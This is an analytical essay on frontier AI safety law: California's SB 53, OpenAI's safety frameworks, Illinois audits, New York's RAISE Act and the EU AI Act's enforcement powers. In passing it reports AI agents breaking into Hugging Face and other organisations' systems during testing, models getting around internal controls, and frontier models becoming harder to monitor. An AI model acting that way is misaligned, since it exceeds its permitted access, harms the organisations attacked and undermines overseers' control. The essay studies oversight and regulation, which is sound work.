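If the case reached court, OpenAI's belief in its own reading could protect its public claims that it had complied, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements. The exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, although a judge might consider an honest mistake less severe and set a lower fine.

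Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or fine appears to have followed. In July, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

### Does legal force make companies promise less?

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Codex allegation, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI identifies it as the company's framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further than the law requires.

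| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models before release, and major new agents even if used only internally | Released models, and internal ones "in some cases" |
| If a model reaches the top capability level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not release the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
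| Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Required at High cyber capability | No specific rule, only "appropriate" safeguards |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
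| Risk categories | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. The criticism is strongest on halting development, since that was the older framework's most drastic promise. It is weaker on outside testing, which OpenAI had already made optional. The newer document is broader in that it covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation and loss of control, but it has no equivalent of the sentence at the centre of the Codex dispute.

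SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid specific or ambitious promises in their safety frameworks. If a company continues development past a named threshold at which it promised to halt, the breach is much easier to prove than if it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The law doesn't reward companies for promising more than it requires, so a careful lawyer would advise a company to put its most ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53.

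Two companies doing the same thing suggests the incentive is real but does not show how strong it is. A fine equal to 13 minutes of revenue is a weak reason to rewrite a policy, and the European code also influenced what OpenAI wrote. Companies also soften their promises without legal pressure, as xAI had done by August 2025, before SB 53 became law.

SB 53 can still apply to the older promises, even though they are in a separate document. It bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If OpenAI said it would halt development at the top capability level but did not intend to, the state could pursue that as a false statement. The attorney general might also argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts as a framework under SB 53, because the law defines a framework by its contents and OpenAI writes that the two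 documents "together describe" its practices. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

### A narrow duty that the state enforces

A law that leads a company to make fewer promises can still protect the public better if it makes the company keep them. Suppose a company makes ten equally valuable promises and keeps four, because nobody can make it keep the rest. If a law leads it to cut the list to five but makes it keep all five, the public gains. The comparison changes if the promises differ in value, because a promise to halt development of a dangerous model might be worth more than several promises to publish reports.

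The Midas Project's September allegation shows that even the narrower document creates duties that outsiders can check. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each of cyber offence, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, and loss of control, and commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments in its reports on new models. The Midas Project looked for the tiers in the system cards for a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none. This required no inside access, whereas the Codex dispute depended on what OpenAI did internally.

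OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments do not obviously fill the gap. OpenAI has a better defence in the newer document, where it promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. However, OpenAI also writes there that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. The lack of manipulation ratings is a weaker basis for a case, because the newer document defines no tiers for manipulation and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

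A narrow duty is worth more than a broad promise only if the state enforces it, and California has announced no fine over either allegation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project also objects that companies write the standards by which others grade them, and that most of those standards are inadequate. Enforcement cannot fix this, but the legislature could by setting minimum requirements for what every company's framework must contain.

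In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposals, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, and to strengthen their defences against models that get around internal controls.

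OpenAI could have taken on these duties without an amendment by writing them into its Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 would then have made them binding on OpenAI alone. An amendment would also bind its competitors.

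## Outside audits under the laws of Illinois, New York and California

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check that it does. An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. Legislators dropped the audit requirement before SB 53 became law.

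Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires outside audits, on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind, with no counterpart in California or New York.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review (2026) notes that many of its duties, including the audits, begin a year later. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that later crosses the threshold, which is the same as California's, has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

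Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.

The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the company would clearly count, but a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee might not, even though it would give the auditor good reason not to offend the client. The Act also does not require companies to change auditors periodically, and it sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

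The audit tests compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which largely copies SB 53's duties on frameworks, risk summaries and misleading statements. A company that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks Section 10, and the auditor should report it. Incident reports and whistleblower protection fall under other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident to the state or punished an employee for speaking up.

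In the report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power. Many companies could do badly on this last point, given that Stelling and colleagues found a median score of zero for having an executive risk officer.

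The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company may require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits help prevent leaks, but they would make it hard to compare thousands of test results.

### Following one adverse finding

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before staff use each new model widely, it will test whether the model can get around the company's monitoring. An auditor finds that the company skipped this test for two models, one of which it plans to release in April 2028.

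The auditor delivers the report to the company on 1 March. The auditor cannot delay the release, and the Act does not require a warning to the state. The company can also hold the auditor to confidentiality.

By 31 March the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may redact the same kinds of information as under SB 53, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The company must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

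The Act does not require the company to run the missing tests. The company could instead delete the promise from its framework, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and face an easier audit the following year. It would still be liable for the tests it had already skipped.

The emergency agency can ask for access only to the redacted report. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, but they gave it no express right to demand one. The agency cannot fine the company for skipping the tests.

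Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation, the maximum would be $4 million, which OpenAI took in about every 53 minutes at its August 2026 revenue. Even with the auditor's finding, the attorney general would still have to prove that the company had broken its framework. But a lawsuit would let the state seek the full report through the court.

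The Act gives nobody in this sequence the right to stop the April release. It leaves other remedies in place, so the attorney general might seek a court order under another Illinois law, but would need separate legal grounds.

One rule in the Act does read like a ban, because from 1 January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers owners, offices and contacts, not risks, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Ignoring the rule for a year would cost a company $365,000 plus the unpaid fees, so in practice the ban works as a small charge for not filing.

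Publishing the audit report could make its finding more costly for the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template. If the company relies on one framework in all three states, the other two attorneys general could read the Illinois report and bring their own cases. A single skipped test might cost the company up to $1 million in each state.

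### The release ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature passed a stricter law in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to National Law Review, critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could also obtain a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

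Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article with one modelled largely on SB 53. The new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require an audit, and its duties and list of violations omit the original ban on unreasonably risky releases. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weaker duties to pressure from the technology industry, although the sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

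Under the original ban, a company would have judged the risk of each release itself, without needing a regulator's prior approval, and the state could have challenged that judgment. But the ban would have held companies to a standard they had not written. Under the final version, a company with a weak framework can legally release a dangerous model if it follows the framework and describes the risks honestly. Companies could fairly object that "unreasonable risk" is vague. Courts apply similar standards in ordinary negligence cases, but have little experience judging whether an AI model might cause a catastrophe.

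The amendment also changed which companies the law covers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The final version reserves most duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that spent $150 million on training but earned $50 million would therefore be exempt from those duties.

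The final version is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each safety topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost it up to $3 million each.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office might use that power to specify how much detail a framework needs, which SB 53 leaves to the courts. It probably could not use regulation to restore the release ban that legislators removed.

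### California's rules for auditors

California still does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills to regulate auditors. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result and the company must have no control over their conclusions. The state can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. The designation covers only the auditor, and the state must say publicly that it does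 not endorse any AI system.

SB 813 also has a limited effect on liability. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, but the jury can still find the developer negligent, perhaps because the auditor examined an older model.

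An earlier version of the bill might have helped developers more. *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, describes a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models in civil cases. The hospital would then have had to rebut that presumption. The final wording gives a company a modest reason to pay for an audit that no law requires, but it does not give the company immunity. Failure to meet a standard under SB 813 also does not by itself make a company liable.

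From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law unless they have registered. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register by supplying their contact details, qualifications and methods and paying a fee. Registration does not test their competence. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

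AB 1405 defines independence more fully than Illinois's law does. An auditor cannot take a job if any financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. That would probably rule out an auditor that has a large consulting contract with the company. Auditors also cannot review their own work or assign anyone who helped run the audited activity at the company within the past 12 months.

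The law is weaker on auditors who go to work for a company they have audited. An earlier version barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company could audit it leniently and apply for a job soon afterward. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

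The audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state. California's register may not cover the Illinois audits, because "state law" in a California statute presumably means California law. If so, an auditor could audit a San Francisco company under Illinois law without registering in California.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (final RAISE Act) | Illinois |
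|---|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power in the Act to block a release on safety grounds | None | None | None |

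### What an audit can add

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why an audit might help. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's framework but could not find out how widely OpenAI used the model internally or what evidence the company's safety staff had reviewed. An auditor under the Illinois law could ask for both. The auditor might still accept OpenAI's reading of the disputed sentence, but the public would have an outsider's account of the facts.

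Audits also make the state more likely to detect a breach, but they do not make up for small fines. In the worked example at the start, raising the chance of a fine from 20% to 80% reduced the fine needed for deterrence from $1 billion to $250 million. Illinois would still need to prove 84 violations, at the maximum rates, to reach the lower figure.

Two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Illinois bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their support suggests that they consider the audit requirement affordable, though it may also mean that they do not expect it to constrain them much.

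#### Who pays the auditor

Illinois prohibits audit fees that depend on the result, but the company still decides which auditor to hire the next year. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, and the few companies large enough to need an audit all know one another. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would weaken this pressure, but none of the three states has adopted it.

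Auditors of AI can also depend on the company for equipment. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Illinois would probably treat the credits as permissible payment, since their value did not depend on the findings. Its rules do not address the risk that a model might be poor at evaluating other models from its own family.

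#### Immature standards

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They wanted qualified auditors, clear procedures and consequences for misconduct before any audit became mandatory.

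That is a good reason to distrust the first few reports, but a weaker reason to delay mandatory audits, because accountants and engineers have little incentive to develop methods for a service that nobody has to buy. The timing is awkward, however, because Illinois's audits begin on the same day as California's deadline for setting its criteria for expert auditors, and a year before its register opens.

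#### Paperwork or safety

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan even if the plan is poor. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit" outside input, so an auditor could not call it a deviation if OpenAI solicited none. Companies already had a reason to keep their legal frameworks vague, and a yearly audit strengthens that reason.

The Assembly committee describes an audit that examined what a piece of software did. American Airlines supplied other airlines with booking software in the 1980s, and the audit found that the software put American's flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. Regulations to correct the bias followed. The Illinois Act does not require an auditor to test a model or judge whether its remaining risk is acceptable, though the duty to assess internal controls leaves room for a more thorough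 review.

Anthropic's proposed law, published in June 2026, would require more. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and would publish their own view of its risk report, including whether they disagreed with its overall risk estimate. The developer could keep confidential details out of the review but could not generally restrict criticism.

### Could Washington override these laws?

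Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that displaces them. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported in June 2025 that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws when New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the following month to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, for instance by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states.

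Neither effort appears to have displaced the three laws. In a survey that PYMNTS summarised in late November 2026, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie listed California's law as in effect and New York's and Illinois's duties as still to come. Congress had passed none of the bipartisan bills that would impose federal audits or allow a dangerous system to be shut down, and the administration largely favoured voluntary measures such as the White House accord. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker gave that inaction as a reason for signing the Illinois bill.

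Illinois lets a company follow a federal standard instead of the Act if the standard includes independent audits and the state's emergency agency finds it substantially equivalent to the Act. New York allows a similar substitution only for incident reports. Neither provision protects the state's law if Congress overrides it with something weaker.

If Congress did so without requiring audits, companies could again choose whether to be audited, as they do under the accord. Illinois's audit duty is especially vulnerable because Congress has all of 2027 to act before the duty begins.

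## The European Union's AI Act: a regulator that can restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act gives a public body the power to block a model on safety grounds. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not, though they let an attorney general seek a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to tell a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these models. The Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, including American developers.

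The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and phased it in. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2026, an amending law postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, but did not delay the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

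### Duties that a company cannot rewrite

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Such a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model, a tenth of California's threshold, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up whose model has systemic risk has the same duties as Google.

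Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Unlike SB 53, Article 55 itself imposes a duty to reduce risk, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can still be in breach. Deleting a promise from its policy does not remove that duty. However, the Act does not define how much risk is too much, so the Commission may have to persuade judges that a company's precautions were inadequate.

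### From a question to a fine

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation |
| 93 | Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke its duties intentionally or negligently |

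An information request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the company "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the company.

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning the AI Office about a systemic risk.

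Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore try to withdraw a model without evaluating it first, although a court would still expect evidence that such a drastic measure was necessary.

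If a company offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also allows the Commission to make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the case. The company could not then withdraw the offer on its own.

Companies have procedural rights at each stage. Article 94 gives them the protections of an existing EU regulation on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company answer them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company can also challenge a withdrawal in court, but the withdrawal stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

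The Commission can "request" that a company withdraw a model. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the legal database Springlex, treats these requests as a means of enforcing companies' obligations, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that refuses one. The Commission cannot switch off the model itself, so the fine would be its main recourse against a company that unlawfully refused to withdraw it. The power works like Calabresi and Melamed's consent rule only if the fine exceeds what the company would gain by refusing.

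### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Article 55 is short, so independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a fuller guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) apply only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, covering at least loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin. It promises to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or by withholding, restricting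 or recalling the model, and then reassess them.

A signatory chooses its own thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024, but it must also explain its decision to a regulator that can challenge it.

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company:

- **Oversight.** A board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership.** Named executives, such as the head of research, manage the risks in their own areas.
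- **Support and monitoring.** A senior person, such as a chief risk officer, helps to assess the risks and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Internal auditors or outsiders check whether the system works.

The Code does not require a company to let any of these people veto a release, so OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger right than the Code requires.

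The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for a reply before releasing it. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has supplied an interim version and is acting in good faith. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what could invalidate that conclusion, and how it made the decision. It may redact the report only where national security law requires, whereas Illinois's emergency agency can request only a redacted audit report.

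Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already met the Code's requirements, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes outside input optional, but the AI Office could still object if OpenAI did not seek any.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm, and they run from the time the company learns that its model was involved.

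| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in fits these categories better than it fits SB 53's narrower definition of an incident.

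### Who signed, and what signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not exempt it from Article 55. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply. Signatories can rely on the Code as evidence, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

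A company can break the Code without breaching the Act. If it skipped an outside evaluation, for example, it could argue that its internal tests met Article 55. Releasing a model after concluding that the risk was unacceptable would be much harder to defend, because the company's own assessment would show that it knew about the danger.

### A release against the company's own assessment

Suppose a signatory with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion finds in February 2027 that its new model can reliably attack the software that runs power grids. The risk is unacceptable under the signatory's own criteria, but the chief executive releases the model on 1 March anyway because a rival is about to launch a similar one.

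The company must give the AI Office a Model Report. If it reports the finding, it gives the AI Office written evidence of a broken commitment and probably of a breach of Article 55. If it leaves the finding out, the AI Office can ask for the test results under Article 91, and a misleading answer would be a separate ground for a fine.

The AI Office receives the results in late March, tests the model in April and confirms the danger. The Commission tells the company that it intends to have the model withdrawn and gives it ten working days to respond. The company might offer to limit the hacking functions to vetted security firms, and the Commission could then make that offer binding. Suppose the company refuses and keeps selling the model.

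For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, because 3 per cent of its turnover exceeds €15 million. That is more than a thousand times SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Whether a €1.2 billion fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain and how likely it thinks the fine is. A company that considers only expected profit will hold back an early release worth €200 million if it sees at least a 17% chance of the maximum fine (200 ÷ 1,200). For a release worth €1 billion, the chance must be at least 83%.

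The Commission rarely fines large companies the maximum. It must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). That was well below 1% of the turnover of Google's parent company, although the law allows up to 10%. If the company in this example expected a fine of €300 million, a quarter of the maximum, it would hold back from the €200 million release only if it thought the chance of that fine was at least 67%.

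Withdrawal can cost a company more than the fine. If the model earned €10 million a day in Europe, 120 days off the market would cost €1.2 billion in sales. The fine would go to public funds, and anyone harmed by an attack on a power grid would have to seek compensation under other rules, such as EU product liability law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's law firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that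 had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply is optional. Mondaq explains that for some other AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request but can be fined for answering falsely. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and mandatory requests for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignored the letter would risk a fine.

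On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face break-in and the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered.

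Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

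Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. The Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and she suspected that companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The five-day reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of its model's involvement, so it is of little use if the company takes months to notice.

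She also said the Act requires the use of outside testers. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the explicit rule about independent evaluators is in the Code. Meta could dispute her view more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, which both signed the Code.

The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek report of 4 December based on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. As of that date, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under the Act for any developer of a general-purpose model.

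### Can any institution compel a laboratory to withdraw a model?

In April 2026 Rost wrote that "no institution can compel a frontier lab to modify, delay, or withdraw a deployment", but elsewhere in the same paper he said the AI Act provides powers to withdraw non-compliant AI systems. The two statements were easier to reconcile in April, when the Commission could not yet use its powers over general-purpose models. Since August, the first has been wrong about European law.

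It was too broad even in April. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The authority acted mainly on privacy grounds, and the service returned after OpenAI made changes, but the order had still taken a leading AI product off a national market.

A narrower version of Rost's claim remains true. No public body is known to have forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model because it could cause a catastrophe. The Commission has the legal power to try but has not yet used it. Any withdrawal it ordered would apply only within the EU.

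Rost rated the Act's capacity for correction "adequate", partly because most member states had been slow to set up national authorities. That delay matters less for general-purpose models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for them.

### Models in testing and internal use

Lawyers quoted in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption puts the inquiry beyond the Commission's powers. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

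A Commission official replied that the Act does not cover the test phase but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act offers some support for this, because its exemption for work done before a model reaches the market does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is acting outside the laboratory. But the developer did not plan a real-world test, so a court might not treat the attack as one. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model in the attack was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption would not cover that model.

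Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest powers are poorly suited to controlling internal use, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability to others. A company could comply by removing the model from sale while its own engineers kept using it to build the next one. The Commission could try to demand internal safeguards to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation. Signatories of the Code do agree to stop developing or using a model while its risks are unacceptable, but the Code is voluntary.

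### Checking what companies report

In 2024 the Commission planned a staff of about 140 for the AI Office. The Office also promotes AI research and industry, so only some of the staff can work on the most capable models. In November, European civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

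The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser on evaluation, according to Mätzler. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Outside experts can help with evaluations, but the Commission still needs enough technical staff to judge their findings and defend them in court.

### Leaving the European market

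A company can avoid some of these rules by not selling a model in Europe. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. When a company withholds a model, Europeans lose access to it but could still suffer from its misuse, since a criminal elsewhere could use it to attack a European hospital.

Fines alone give a large company little reason to leave the European market. If a quarter of the €40 billion in the earlier example came from Europe, leaving would cost the company €10 billion in sales each year, far more than a single maximum fine. Delaying one model there seems more likely because it is cheaper. Leaving also would not cancel a fine for an earlier breach, although the EU would find it harder to collect from a company with no assets there.

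A recall is weakest against open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The developer could stop distributing them, but it could not retrieve existing copies.

### Delay

The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests that a contested case could take years. The Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings under that law since 2023 but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

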